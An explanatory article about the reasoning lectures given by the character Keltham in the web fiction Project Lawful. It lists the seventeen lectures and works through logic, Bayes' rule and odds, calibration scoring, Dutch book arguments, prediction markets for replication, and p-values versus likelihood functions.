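# Keltham's lectures on probability, science and economics in Project Lawful

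## The story, the classroom and the readers' list of lectures

*Project Lawful*, which many readers call *planecrash*, is a very long work of online fiction by two principal authors. One, writing as Iarwain, is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning who earlier wrote the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The other uses the pen name lintamande. The hero, Keltham, is a young man from an invented world that teaches its children the mathematics of reasoning. He lands in a fantasy country where nobody has heard of this mathematics, and he starts giving lectures. The story includes the lectures at length, and some readers now read it mainly for them.

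The story was already over a million words long when Yudkowsky announced it on the discussion site LessWrong in *ProjectLawful.com* (2022), and the finished text is about 1.8 million. He recommended it to admirers of the Harry Potter novel who felt that its hero's "rationality lectures aren't long enough", and warned that Project Lawful, which contains explicit sexual material, was not for children.

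*Project Lawful* is glowfic, a form in which several authors write a story together as a series of forum posts, each belonging to one character. A continuous series of posts is called a thread, and *Project Lawful* has at least six long ones, beginning with *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*. The character's name and portrait appear beside each post. The authors change the portrait to suit the character's mood, and sometimes they leave the text blank and use only the portrait to show the character's response. Yudkowsky writes Keltham and everything about his home world. Lintamande writes most of the surrounding country and many of its people, and a few other writers take minor parts.

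### A teacher from dath ilan

Keltham's home is dath ilan, an alternative Earth with far better institutions than the real one. He dies there in a plane crash and wakes in Golarion, the world of the Pathfinder role-playing game, where he meets Carissa Sevar, a wizard in the army of a country called Cheliax. According to the plot summary in TV Tropes' *Project Lawful*, he had hoped to grow rich by investing, marry about two dozen women and have 144 children, to show his civilisation that it undervalued selfish people like him. He still has this ambition in Golarion. In his first conversation with Carissa, he notices that her people lack "explicit math about inexploitable equilibria", meaning situations such as an efficient market, in which no participant can find an easy profit that everyone else has missed. He reasons that they must therefore lack a great deal of other knowledge, and that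 a person who supplies it can do very well.

Cheliax is a poor, medieval country that serves Hell, whose god, Asmodeus, stands for tyranny and slavery. Its rulers welcome Keltham because they want to use his science and industry to conquer the world. They cannot get what they need by torture, because they need years of willing explanation, which he would be unlikely to give to people he knew were working for Hell. So they build a research project around him, choose his students, and control what he sees and reads. They hope that by the time he learns the truth, they will have drawn his morals closer to their own. Keltham sometimes doubts his hosts, and his attempts to settle those doubts are also a long exercise in weighing evidence.

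The deception lasts until the end of the sixth thread. When Keltham understands what Hell does to the dead, he decides he would rather see all of creation destroyed than let Hell go on doing it. At the end of the story, he makes himself a god and bargains with the other gods to close Hell down.

His teaching does damage well before that. Much of it is about noticing self-deception. In Cheliax the authorities read minds and punish heresy, so people stay safe by not looking closely at what they believe. According to TV Tropes, a student who discovers that she does not believe in Asmodeus, and can no longer pretend otherwise even to herself, may break down mentally.

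### Seventeen lectures in order

The lectures are scattered through the story, often many thousands of words apart. A LessWrong user compiled an index to them, *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful*, and thanked another user, Towards_Keeperhood, for paying for the work. The index was online by 4 April 2025 and was probably posted on 1 April, since it opens with a note that it is not an April Fools' joke. Each of its 17 entries links to where the lecture starts in the thread, gives an episode number in an audio version, and quotes an opening line so that someone with the e-book can search for it. Three entries also point to older essays by Yudkowsky that cover the same material.

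| Lecture | Audio episode | Setting, subject or linked essay |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 9 | Logic |
| Evolution | 15 | Starts with a summary for students who missed earlier conversations |
| Negotiation | 39 | A quick review of how people in dath ilan learn to bargain |
| Probability 1 | 73 | Keltham hopes that this is "the good part" |
| Probability 2 | 82 | Keltham addresses the class as "co-researchers" |
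| Utility | 107 | An hour of teaching before dinner |
| Probable utility | 110 | A further attempt at Utility, in a morning lecture |
| Cooperation 1 | 112 | Jumps ahead to part of the theory of Coordination |
| Cooperation 2 | 117 | Harder mathematics of decisions, in Keltham's own language; links to *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* |
| Governance | 120 | An optional lecture on how dath ilan runs itself |
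| To hell with science | 128 | Scientific method, in a more crowded classroom |
| To earth with science | 132 | Scientific practice on Earth, in a scene set in another universe |
| Chemistry | 134 | Practical chemistry |
| How to relate to beliefs | 136 | For three students only; links to *A Fable of Science and Politics* and *Belief in Belief* |
| The alien maths of dath ilan | 138 | The Rule of Succession and statistical inference |
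| What the truth can destroy | 146 | The student Pilar Pineda's crisis; links to *The Bottom Line* |
| Lecture on wants | 148 | A reply to Pilar's question about what people should want |

Keltham uses the word Law for most of this material, meaning the mathematical structures that he believes govern good reasoning in any world. He divides it into Validity, Probability, Utility and Coordination, and the first ten lectures loosely follow that division. Negotiation comes long before the utility theory it depends on, though, and Keltham admits to skipping a whole topic, Decision, on his way to Cooperation. The lectures on belief near the end are training in self-observation. Keltham gives the first of them to three students as a lesson for would-be Keepers, members of an order in dath ilan who take such training to its extreme. The compiler thinks one could in principle read the lectures without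 the rest of the story, but is unsure how easy they would be to follow.

### Why logic comes first

Keltham comes from an advanced civilisation, but he starts with logic rather than steam engines or antibiotics, and he explains why in class. He is much more confident that Validity, Probability and Utility hold in Golarion than that he knows why its snowflakes have six-fold symmetry. On Earth, the symmetry comes from the way water molecules lock together in ice. In a world with gods and spells, it might have another cause. Everything specific that Keltham knows could be false there, and he wants his students to see that his most general knowledge would still be true. Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash*, a fan-made guide to the early part of the story, marks the end of the chapter "One Equals One" with a similar thought: "Physics disasters are BAD but math disasters are SO MUCH WORSE."

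An inference is valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Suppose that no tile in a box is both red and blue, and that one tile in the box, t, is red. Then t is not blue. In symbols, with ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the premises ¬(red(t) ∧ blue(t)) and red(t) yield ¬blue(t). This inference doesn't depend on what the tile is made of or on the laws of physics. Now replace the second premise with "t is not blue" and conclude that t is red. If t were green, both premises would be true and the conclusion false, so this inference is invalid. It stays invalid even if every tile in the box happens to be red or blue. Adding that fact about t as a premise, ¬(¬red(t) ∧ ¬blue(t)), makes the inference valid.

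Keltham's students make mistakes with formulas of this kind. One of them, Patxi, tentatively offers ¬(red(h) ∧ blue(h)) together with ¬(¬red(h)) ∧ (¬blue(h)). The first part means that h does not have both colours. The second, as Patxi brackets it, means that h is red and not blue. If the brackets had enclosed everything after the first ¬, it would have meant that h has at least one of the two colours, which is probably what Patxi intended.

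Keltham expects such mistakes. He tells the class to say their really bad wrong answers aloud, and elsewhere he tries to explain why a wrong answer is better than none. An answer said aloud leaves a record that the student cannot quietly revise. Keltham half remembers experiments in which people who had not committed to an answer later came to think that their old way of reasoning would have handled the question perfectly well.

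The lecture also has a more ambitious aim. When Keltham turns to probability, he says the earlier material was "trying to show you what Law is at all". One reviewer of the story describes the pattern Keltham has in mind as listing some requirements that any sensible solution to a problem should meet, then proving that exactly one mathematical structure meets them. For logic, the reviewer takes the proof to be some combination of two theorems about first-order logic, the system that handles "and", "not" and statements about all or some of the objects under discussion. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that whatever follows from a set of first-order premises has a proof from those premises. Lindström's theorem shows that no more expressive logic keeps both of two convenient properties of first-order logic. One of these is compactness, which means that a whole set of statements can be true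 together if every finite part of it can. The reviewer considers logic the weakest example of the pattern, and with reason, because first-order logic cannot uniquely describe even the ordinary counting numbers. Any list of first-order axioms true of 0, 1, 2 and so on is also true of some larger structure with extra "numbers" beyond all of these.

Keltham is right that a valid inference remains valid in any world, which is his reason for starting with logic. But logic supplies no premises, so it cannot teach a student what burns or dissolves in Golarion. Keltham has to find that out by testing. He remembers how dath ilan makes industrial chemicals such as sulfuric acid, and his experiments show that a minor spell, Prestidigitation, can replace some of the equipment that Golarion lacks. Probability and Utility also require a step from theorems about an ideal reasoner to advice for a human one,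 which the comparison with snowflakes does not justify.

### How readers reach the lectures, and what they make of them

According to the Glowfic Wiki's word counts, a reader who starts at the beginning reads about 64,000 words before reaching the chapters with the Validity lecture. Those chapters, including the students' attempts at the exercises, take up about 23,000 more. Volunteers have made e-books, with and without the portraits, and a serial audiobook with AI-generated voices, to which the episode numbers in the list evidently refer. One admirer of the audiobook advises keeping the text open during the lectures, since equations and lists of numbers are hard to follow by ear. The wiki's table of contents, which divides the early story into 38 titled chapters, grew out of a read-along show called "It Makes Sense If You Understand Decision Theory". The notes to one of the show's episodes,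 The Methods of Rationality Podcast's *Hermione Raised By Voldemort vs The Lizard Keepers*, credit the weekly reading guide to a fan named Cakoluchiam. Other readers excerpt the parts they value. *Keltham on Becoming more Truth-Oriented*, a LessWrong post, reproduces much of the late teaching on belief.

Readers disagree about how well the lectures teach. An entry in the 2025 review contest of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, praises the explanations. TV Tropes calls the mathematics correct but the delivery awkward, because Keltham is a teenager who has never taught mathematics, and says readers may find it hard to learn from him. The awkwardness is partly characterisation, but that doesn't help a reader who wants to learn probability. One commenter under *ProjectLawful.com*, who had read perhaps 15% of the story, kept wanting to read textbooks instead. Another credited the story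 and lintamande's other glowfic with a much deeper understanding of honesty and trustworthiness, but found it hard to say how much of this came from *Project Lawful* itself. These opinions come from people who chose to read the story, and none of them measured what they had learned.

Readers complain most often about the length. A podcaster who had spent 16 months on a read-through of a 1.6-million-word web novel tried the same with *Project Lawful* and gave up after 200,000 words. The podcaster estimated that the story had by then delivered about as much action as a normal novel fits into 25,000 words. The podcaster found the brief stretches of mathematics interesting but thought the plot and characters moved too slowly. Other readers think a good editor could cut the book to a third of its length, though one who read it for about three hours a day over six weeks would not have wanted it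 shorter.

Another reader thinks this complaint is misdirected because the plot teaches more than the lectures do. In this reader's view, people learn decision theory by watching the characters use it, and they learn ideas about AI the same way. This reader's example is corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. The story shows the problem from the perspective of those being steered, as Hell's servants must work out how to be guided by a god who is far more intelligent than they are and can send them only scraps of instruction.

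A late thread, *the meeting of their minds*, is an example of this kind of teaching. With no class listening and a world depending on his reasoning, Keltham has to decide whether to make himself feel less pain at the thought of destroying the world. He reasons that a coherent agent would almost never alter its own goals in this way. Even if it expects to act the same afterwards, the altered goals might lead to a different choice in some situation, and by its present goals, that chance is a loss.

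The reviewer who described the pattern behind Keltham's Law agrees that fiction conveys a worldview well, but sees a problem in Yudkowsky writing worlds where his worldview wins. The arrangement of the gods in Golarion seems finely tuned to make his decision theory and corrigibility important, so his ideas succeed under conditions he designed himself.

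## Probability, evidence and belief

Keltham's Probability lectures teach his students how to judge how far to trust a premise, which logic alone can't settle. He begins by making the class commit to numbers. He asks Meritxell, the top student in her year, how many graduates of her wizard academy have an Intelligence of 15, 16 or 17, which people in Golarion can measure. She says there are more 15s than 16s and more 16s than 17s. When Keltham asks for figures, even wrong ones, she guesses ten 14s, ten 15s, a couple of 16s and perhaps one 17 in a class of a little over two hundred.

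Her figures, unlike her first answer, support a conclusion about who gets into the academy. Keltham estimates that for every person in the population with Intelligence 18, there are six or seven with 17, 40 with 16, 200 with 15 and 650 with 14. If 14s and 15s are equally common at the academy, then someone with 15 is about three times as likely to get in as someone with 14.

Another student, Asmodia, asks how Keltham, a newcomer, could know the make-up of Golarion's population. He has used the bell curve, on which the share of people at x standard deviations above the average is proportional to e^(−x²/2). The standard deviation measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Intelligence 14 is two standard deviations above average, and each further point adds half a standard deviation. The formula, which he writes on the wall, gives ratios of about 1, 6.5, 33, 131 and 403 for Intelligence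 18 down to 14. These increasingly differ from his estimates at the lower scores, though 14s still outnumber 15s by about three to one.

Asmodia objects that this seems the wrong kind of thing to be mathematics. Keltham agrees that it is not a validity, because one can coherently imagine a population with a different shape. The Law of Probability gives something weaker, a conclusion that is very likely true given only a few premises.

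### From counting to formulas

The class then practices the algebra. Among wizards of the fifth circle, a high rank, 40% know the spell Dimension Door, 80% know Dimension Door or Teleport, and 30% know both. The students have to work out what percentage know Teleport. Keltham writes the first figure as P(Dimension Door ◁ 5th) = 40%, where ◁ means "given", like the vertical bar in textbooks on Earth.

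A student named Gregoria imagines a hundred such wizards. Eighty have at least one of the spells and 30 have both, so 50 have exactly one. Ten of these have only Dimension Door, which leaves 40 with only Teleport. Adding the 30 who have both gives 70 with Teleport. She worries that she hasn't used the rule from earlier in the lesson, but her counting amounts to a proof of the usual rule, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). With her numbers, 80 = 70 + 40 − 30.

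Dath ilan has a list of English statements that anyone competent in probability should be able to turn into correct formulas. A similar statement from the classroom, "Most wizards who know Dimension Door also know Teleport", becomes P(Teleport | Dimension Door) > 1/2. The probability of A given B is P(A and B) / P(B), which here is 30/40, or 75%, so the statement is true. The reverse, that most wizards who know Teleport also know Dimension Door, is false, because that probability is 30/70, or about 43%.

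A second sentence comes from a confusion about birds. The students estimate that one bird in a thousand is really a spy in disguise or a wizard's familiar. Keltham reckons that dath ilan has 100 billion birds. If Golarion has as many, there would be one false bird for every ten of its billion people. A student explains that they had actually been estimating the chance that a bird is a familiar *given* that it has landed on an academy windowsill and is watching you. The student adds that a bird on somebody's shoulder is much more likely still to be a familiar. In symbols, P(familiar | shoulder) > P(familiar | windowsill) > P(familiar).

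When a student claims to be surprised by his suspicions, Keltham retorts that of course they'd say that if they were in on the Conspiracy. In probability terms, he is saying that P(statement | conspiracy) is high. This is true, but by itself it is not evidence of a conspiracy, because an innocent student might be just as likely to say the same thing.

### Weighing a conspiracy

Bayes' rule makes that comparison exact. The probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Writing the same equation for "not H" and dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves a multiplication:

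posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Keltham starts with odds of 1 to 100 that Cheliax is deceiving him. He then makes three observations, each four times likelier if he is being deceived. The odds become 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 to 100, or 64 to 100, which is a probability of 64/164, about 39%. Two more such observations would raise it to 91%. The evidence affects the odds only through how well each hypothesis predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* likewise presumes that hypotheses should be judged by what they imply about the likelihood of the evidence.

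The multiplication requires the observations to be independent given each hypothesis. If all three oddities come from one student who misremembered one instruction, the second and third add almost nothing, and the odds are nearer 4 to 100. The odds are also wrong if someone searches a thousand details and reports only the three strangest. Those three don't each count as four-to-one evidence, because an honest country would also have three strange details in a thousand. An early chapter on Glowfic Wiki, "Going Meta", ends with a warning about this: if you look for "enough tiny signs like that, you will eventually find some".

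The conspirators also estimate how evidence would change Keltham's beliefs, and Asmodia gets the arithmetic wrong. During the talk about birds, a student named Ione asks Keltham, half joking, whether the class has just given itself away. Asmodia secretly reprimands her, warning that Keltham may think people are twice as likely to ask such things if there is a conspiracy, and that ten doublings would raise his probability of a conspiracy from 0.1% to more than 100%. She sees at once that this can't be right.

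Her mistake is to double the probability instead of the odds. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and ten doublings make that 1,024 to 999, or just over 50%. Her shortcut is nearly right for small probabilities, but doubling the odds can never take the probability past 100%. She is still right to worry, because ten slips, each barely suspicious, are enough to make Keltham think a plot as likely as not.

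### Tests that are hard to fake

Ione replies that the others don't understand the world they are trying to fake. In a country where nobody risks torture for a wrong question, people would ask clever questions, and Keltham would notice if nobody around him dared to. Silence is therefore also evidence of a conspiracy. Suppose honest students would make a remark like hers one time in five, and frightened conspirators never would. Each silence is then 1.25 times as likely (1/0.8) if there is a conspiracy, and ten silences multiply the odds of a conspiracy by about nine. To avoid detection, the conspirators have to produce suspicious-looking events as often as they would happen in an innocent country.

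Keltham can use ordinary numerical questions to test whether he is being lied to. He tells the class that a large share of false birds might have implied a larger planetary population than he had been told of, and therefore a conspiracy with more resources. A liar who doesn't see what the question bears on cannot tell which answer is safe. The answer also has to fit claims made at other times, so one invented figure may contradict several others. The bell curve is worse for the deceivers. Keltham mentions that he could use a room of randomly chosen people, none unusually tall, to estimate how many very tall people the whole country has. The next thought in the text is that whoever is writing the false history of Cheliax had better be praying to the god Nethys, because nothing else could make the plan work.

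Keltham also gets some evidence without running a test. The wizard who first brought him to Cheliax understood what he meant by the square root of the average squared difference from the average (the standard deviation). Keltham concludes that somebody in Cheliax knows far more about probability than his class has heard of, but he sets the puzzle aside and carries on teaching. The wizard's knowledge has an innocent explanation, since wizards at the frontier discuss such things in the long weeks between raids, so its likelihood ratio is modest.

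In a later lesson, Keltham separates choosing a test from interpreting its result. The Law of Probability covers only the interpretation. Choosing a test means acting to get information one wants, so it also needs Utility, the part of Law concerned with goals. One reader takes this as Yudkowsky's answer to proposals for AI systems that would understand the world better than people do but never plan anything. On this reading, even deciding what to look at next is a form of planning.

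### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Bayes' rule divides belief among the hypotheses someone has listed, but the true one may not be among them. Keltham reaches this problem with two minutes left on the spell that lets the class share his language, and calls it the deepest question they have met. There are infinitely many possible hypotheses, and a human can consider only a few. It may be correct to give nearly all one's belief to "something I haven't thought of", but that doesn't help anyone choose what to do.

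His partial answer is to check whether every current hypothesis is scoring worse than would be expected if it were true. Dath ilan scores forecasts in "lost 2s", the number of times one must halve 1 to reach the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Statisticians measure the same loss in bits. A forecast of 50% loses one bit whether or not the event happens, and a forecast of 25% loses two bits if it does. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of zero has an infinite loss.

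Yudkowsky's earlier essay *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* derives this score from two requirements. The first is that forecasters should get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Suppose a light flashes red half the time, and blue or green the rest. If the score were just the probability given to the colour that appeared, a forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain of red. The second requirement is that a sequence of flashes should get the same total score whether it is predicted as a whole or one flash at a time. A forecaster who gives 60% to green on the first flash, and then 25% to blue on the second, has given 15% to the whole sequence. The score has to be a logarithm so that scores add when probabilities multiply.

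A forecast held at 90% loses 0.15 bits when it comes true and 3.32 bits when it fails. If nine in ten such forecasts come true, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits, which is the loss a forecaster should expect at 90% confidence. If only half come true, the average is 1.74 bits, worse than the one bit lost by answering 50% to everything. A well-calibrated forecaster would get at least two out of four wrong about one time in 19, but at least five out of ten wrong only about once in 600 tries. After a result that unlikely, it is reasonable to suspect the model behind the forecasts.

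This is a test of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Anyone can be calibrated on yes-or-no questions by always saying 50%. The essay compares that person with one who says 90% on ten questions and gets eight right. The second person is overconfident, but loses only 7.9 bits in total, compared with 10 for the first, because they can partly tell true answers from false ones. Saying 80% instead would have cut the loss to 7.2 bits.

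When the existing hypotheses score badly, Keltham advises putting effort into new ones in proportion to how badly things are going, and perhaps spreading the existing probabilities more evenly. He thinks people don't usually put a number on the chance that all their hypotheses are wrong. The reader who drew the lesson about AI disagrees, and argues that any particular amount of adjustment already implies a number. A crude version of this calculation gives a 1% prior to "I don't know", a hypothesis that assigns 50% to every forecast, and 99% to the favoured model. Suppose the favoured model then makes ten forecasts at 90% and five fail. That record is about 165 times more likely under "I don't know" than under the favoured model, so the probability of "I don't know" rises to about 63%. This is a useful warning that the favoured model may be wrong, but it doesn't show what a better model might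 be.

Keltham's check can also miss patterns. If a coin lands heads once, then tails five times, then heads 25 times, someone who believes that the coin is fair and the flips are independent loses exactly one bit per flip, as predicted. The same would be true of any sequence. Other checks can reveal the pattern, such as counting how often heads came after heads (24 times out of 25) and after tails (one time out of five). But someone has to think of running such a check, and anyone who runs enough of them will also find meaningless patterns.

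### Handling one's own beliefs

All of this assumes that people state the probabilities they actually hold. Keltham's private lesson for Meritxell, Pilar and Asmodia covers cases where they don't. *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful* links the lesson to two of Yudkowsky's older essays. In *A Fable of Science and Politics*, an underground people is divided into factions over the colour of the sky, and several of them reach the surface and see it. *Belief in Belief* borrows a story about a man who says there is a dragon in his garage and has an excuse ready for every test. He must have an accurate picture of the garage somewhere in his mind, or he wouldn't know in advance which results to explain away.

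Keltham describes a child who insists there is an invisible creature in the closet but refuses every bet about it. *Keltham on Becoming more Truth-Oriented* reproduces a text in which he asks his students to distinguish between what they actually expect to happen, what they think they ought to believe, and what others will reward them for saying. Bets separate what they expect from the other two. He wants students to notice the feeling of social pressure before it produces any argument, and to switch it off without adopting the opposite belief.

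He continues the training with Pilar alone, after she asks him to try to break her with dath ilan's truths. His main principle comes from Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line*. If you write a conclusion at the bottom of a page and then fill in arguments above it, the arguments can't make the conclusion more reliable, because its reliability depends on whatever led you to write it. A courtier paid to say that Cheliax is honest will say so whether or not it is, so the statement's likelihood ratio is 1. This applies to the conclusion but not to every argument, since a hired advocate may still cite a real document that the reader didn't know about.

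The practical exercises are deliberately silly. Keltham argues that humans are fish because anything born to two fish is by definition a fish, and he has Pilar argue that nobody should ever go outside. She is supposed to notice how her mind strains, and to stop when she feels the same strain while arguing seriously. Pilar objects that this makes all argument look meaningless, since he was fairly persuasive about the fish. He answers that she needs to get better at judging which steps an argument may take. He also warns that skill at finding flaws makes people stupider if they use it mostly on conclusions they dislike.

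She also should not treat her wish for something to be true as evidence that it is false. To guess every coin flip wrong, a person would need excellent information about the coin, which wishful thinking does not contain. Another warning is against updating twice on the same observation. Someone who counts one piece of four-to-one evidence twice multiplies the odds by 16 instead of 4.

It is unclear how well any of this would work on a real person, because the method relies on people recognising a faint mental strain, and Keltham's students can borrow a spell, Owl's Wisdom, that sharpens this kind of perception.

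### Why update by Bayes' rule at all?

The usual defence of the rule is a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the person taking them considers individually fair, but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose Keltham thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain student will contradict herself tomorrow (call this E), and an 80% chance of deception if she does. But he plans to assign deception a probability of only 60% if he sees E. A bookmaker who knows this can proceed as follows.

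1. Today Keltham pays 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he is being deceived, with a refund if E does not happen.
2. He also takes an even bet, winning 10 cents if E happens and losing 10 cents if it does not.
3. If E happens, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 60 cents, which Keltham now considers fair.

If E happens, Keltham loses 20 cents on the ticket and wins 10 cents on the side bet. If E does not happen, he gets his refund and loses 10 cents on the side bet, so he is down 10 cents either way. If he had planned to move to 80%, as Bayes' rule requires, he would have lost nothing on the resale and the trick would have failed.

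The argument assumes that Keltham will learn for certain whether E happened, and that E was on his list of possibilities beforehand. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the first assumption in what he called radical probabilism. Somebody who looks at a cloth in poor light may think it more likely to be green without having learned any statement for certain. If Keltham half hears the student and his probability for E goes from 50% to 70%, the ordinary rule doesn't apply, because he hasn't learned for certain whether E happened. Jeffrey's rule instead takes a weighted average. If the probability of deception is 80% given E and 20% otherwise, its new probability is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%.

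A strict Bayesian can reply that some observation is always certain, even if it is only "I had an experience as of hearing that". One present-day defender of Jeffrey's view grants that this can be made to work, but notes that the reasoner must then model every way that ears, nerves and memory can fail. The defender adds that beliefs can change through thought alone, as when a person finishes a long calculation. Nearly any change of belief counts as Bayesian if one may invent suitable evidence for it afterwards, so the Dutch book argument cannot show that the strict rule is the only rational one.

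Even without the strict rule, Jeffrey's theory still requires beliefs to settle down in the long run and to be calibrated. *Logical induction* (Garrabrant 2020) describes an algorithm for forming beliefs about mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It meets a standard related to the Dutch book, under which no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits by betting against the algorithm.

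The objection doesn't affect Keltham's calculations about the conspiracy, because "Ione asked that question" is about as definite as evidence gets. It matters more for the claim that Law allows only one correct way to change one's mind. Keltham's own advice on unconsidered hypotheses already goes beyond the strict rule, which has no step for adding a new hypothesis.

### A world written to suit the method

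A reviewer complained that Yudkowsky's worldview wins in worlds he designed. The complaint was mainly about the story's gods, but it also applies to Keltham's lectures. His enemies fear exactly the kind of inference he teaches, and the authors supplied the clues for it.

One reply is that the mathematics does not depend on the plot. Prior odds of 1 to 100 and three likelihood ratios of 4 give a probability of 39% in any story. Another is that Keltham's task in the story is not easy. Lintamande writes most of Cheliax, so Yudkowsky does not control all the evidence Keltham sees. Keltham has the best training his world gives an ordinary child, yet for six long threads he fails to work out whom he is serving. His failure fairly illustrates the limits of Bayes' rule when opponents choose what evidence you see.

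These replies are stronger on the theorems and the plot's fairness than on the likelihoods. A reader can check the multiplication, but whether a slip like Ione's is twice as common among liars depends on how people behave, which in a novel is up to the authors.

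## Scientific method and statistical inference

Outside a novel, likelihoods have to come from observation, and people botch experiments or lie about them. In the lecture "to hell with science", Keltham explains how dath ilan decides which results to believe. His example is a claim that somebody can refine ten pounds of ore into twenty pounds of spellsilver, a magical metal.

### Paying for a replication

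People in dath ilan trade on such claims in prediction markets. They bet on what would happen if competent outsiders with a good record, whom Keltham calls replicators, tried the same procedure. The experimenter's own report doesn't settle the market, and neither does a video, since a determined fraud could have staged one. A share pays a fixed sum, say $1, if the claim holds up and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 4 cents implies a probability of about 4%. The price for the ore claim would start very near zero.

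A sane discoverer checks the work again and usually finds a blunder, such as a broken set of scales. One who finds no blunder buys shares at under 1 cent. The price creeps up, and at about 2 cents sceptics start selling because they think a crank is handing them easy money. If the claim is important and the price reaches 20 cents, an outside investor will pay for a replication, since a confirmed result would sell for more than five times the cost. A price of 20 cents implies a one-in-five chance that the claim is true, so the investor would break even at exactly five times the cost.

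If the price never rises above 4 cents, the discoverer personally hires the replicators and must raise any objections to their method before the result comes in. Most people who do this lose much of their savings and learn about overconfidence. Very occasionally, the experiment works, the shares pay 25 times what they cost, and newspapers celebrate the discoverer as a hero.

This system needs traders who will sell shares to the discoverer. In an invented example, a replication costs $10,000 and the discoverer thinks it has an even chance of succeeding, so each 4-cent share carries an expected profit of 46 cents. About 21,700 shares, costing under $900, would cover the cost of the replication on average. The sellers, however, would risk losing more than $20,000. Plenty of traders might take that risk on a claim as outrageous as the one about the ore, but there may be no traders at all for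 the melting point of an obscure compound.

Researchers on Earth have tried part of this. I2SC's *Prediction Markets for Science* (2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which Dreber and colleagues had participants trade on the outcomes of the Reproducibility Project, a large effort to repeat published psychology studies. Market prices predicted 71% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 58% for a survey of the same people. This is decent evidence that prices can pool what researchers privately suspect, but it doesn't show that a market would get replications paid for, because the project was going to run them anyway. *A Hybrid Prediction Market Design for Scientific Replication Forecasting* (2025) continues the work on designing such markets.

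A LessWrong post also called *Prediction Markets for Science* describes a benefit for the public, who could learn the current state of expert opinion from a market price. Its example comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who thought a market could have helped newspapers convey how little most scientists believed in cold fusion.

*Utopian Science* (2014), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, also described a forerunner of dath ilan's system. Researchers with a good argument for an experiment find people willing to bet on the result, perhaps at 10 to 1. If people still disagree after the experiment, they bet again on a replication. The suggested test for who wins is an effect size above 0.4 with p < 0.05, but the p-value is the statistic that Yudkowsky most wants scientists to give up.

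### One coin, two p-values

The thread "to earth with science" discusses how Earth does science. Yudkowsky's standard example of what is wrong with Earth's approach is a coin that lands heads five times and then tails. He has used it in his glowfic and essays, and works through it most fully in a dialogue on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) is true. Many journals treat a p-value below 0.05 as "statistically significant". In *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, Yudkowsky has a Bayesian, a Scientist and a confused undergraduate discuss how this applies to the coin flips HHHHHT. He warns that his Scientist may not do justice to frequentists, the statisticians who judge a method by how often it would go wrong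 over many uses.

The p-value for the sequence HHHHHT depends on when the experimenter intended to stop flipping. If the plan was to flip exactly six times, there are 64 possible sequences, and 14 are at least as lopsided as HHHHHT: two in which all six flips match and twelve in which one flip differs from the rest. The p-value is 14/64, or 0.22, which is not significant. If the plan was to flip until the first tail, a result is at least this extreme when the first five flips are all heads. A fair coin does that one time in 32, so the p-value is 0.03, which is significant.

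The comparison is a little unfair, because 0.22 includes results lopsided toward tails and 0.03 doesn't. Counting only heads under the six-flip plan gives 7/64, or 0.11. That is still above 0.05, so the result is still significant under one plan and not the other.

Yudkowsky proposes reporting how probable each hypothesis made the actual data. Let f be the coin's long-run share of heads. The probability of HHHHHT is f⁵(1 − f) under both the six-flip plan and the plan to flip until the first tail. As a function of f, this is the likelihood function. If a report on the six-flip plan gave only the number of tails, the likelihood would be six times as large, because the tail could fall in any of six places, but the 6 cancels in any comparison between two values of f.

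| Share of heads (f) | Probability of HHHHHT | Compared with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.01% | 1/146 |
| 1/2 | 1.6% | 1 |
| 5/6 | 6.7% | 4.3 |
| 9/10 | 5.9% | 3.8 |

The function peaks at f = 5/6, the share of heads actually observed.

One LessWrong user began writing a post to prove Yudkowsky wrong about this, but found while working out the algebra that he was right. Reaching a sixth flip had seemed to be evidence of bias, because under the second plan the flipping usually stops early if the coin is fair. But Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the sequence that occurred, which is the same under both plans, even though the plans give very different probabilities to sequences that did not occur, such as HTHTHT.

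### Reporting the whole function

Under this proposal a paper would print the likelihood function and the raw data, so that anyone with a new hypothesis could test it. No result would count as negative. Ten flips that come out HHTHTTTHHH would normally be reported as a failure to find bias, but they favour a fair coin over a 5/6 coin by 3.8 to 1. Yudkowsky hopes this would make researchers less likely to leave dull results unpublished, though he admits that journals would still prefer results that show a coin is biased to results that show it is fair.

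Likelihood ratios would also make separate experiments easier to combine. Ratios from independent experiments can be multiplied together, as Keltham does when weighing his suspicions about Cheliax, but p-values of 0.05 and 0.01 cannot. If every hypothesis fits the pooled data badly, either the experiments took place under different conditions or nobody has yet thought of the true explanation.

The paper would not include an estimate of how probable the hypothesis is after the experiment. Yudkowsky's Bayesian insists on this because that posterior probability depends on a prior and on all the other evidence, some of which the experimenter may never have seen. Leaving it out removes the common objection that Bayesian statistics lets scientists make up priors and publish the results, though readers still need priors to decide what to believe.

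Likelihoods can also explain why scientists value risky predictions. Hart and Franks (2026), in *Rethinking the Scientific Method*, argue that scientists often disagree about evidence because they hold different theories of knowledge without realising it. Some are confirmationists, who look for observations that support a hypothesis, and others are falsificationists, who look for observations that could refute it. Hart and Franks think each side has an insight but also serious problems, and they offer Bayesian reasoning as an alternative.

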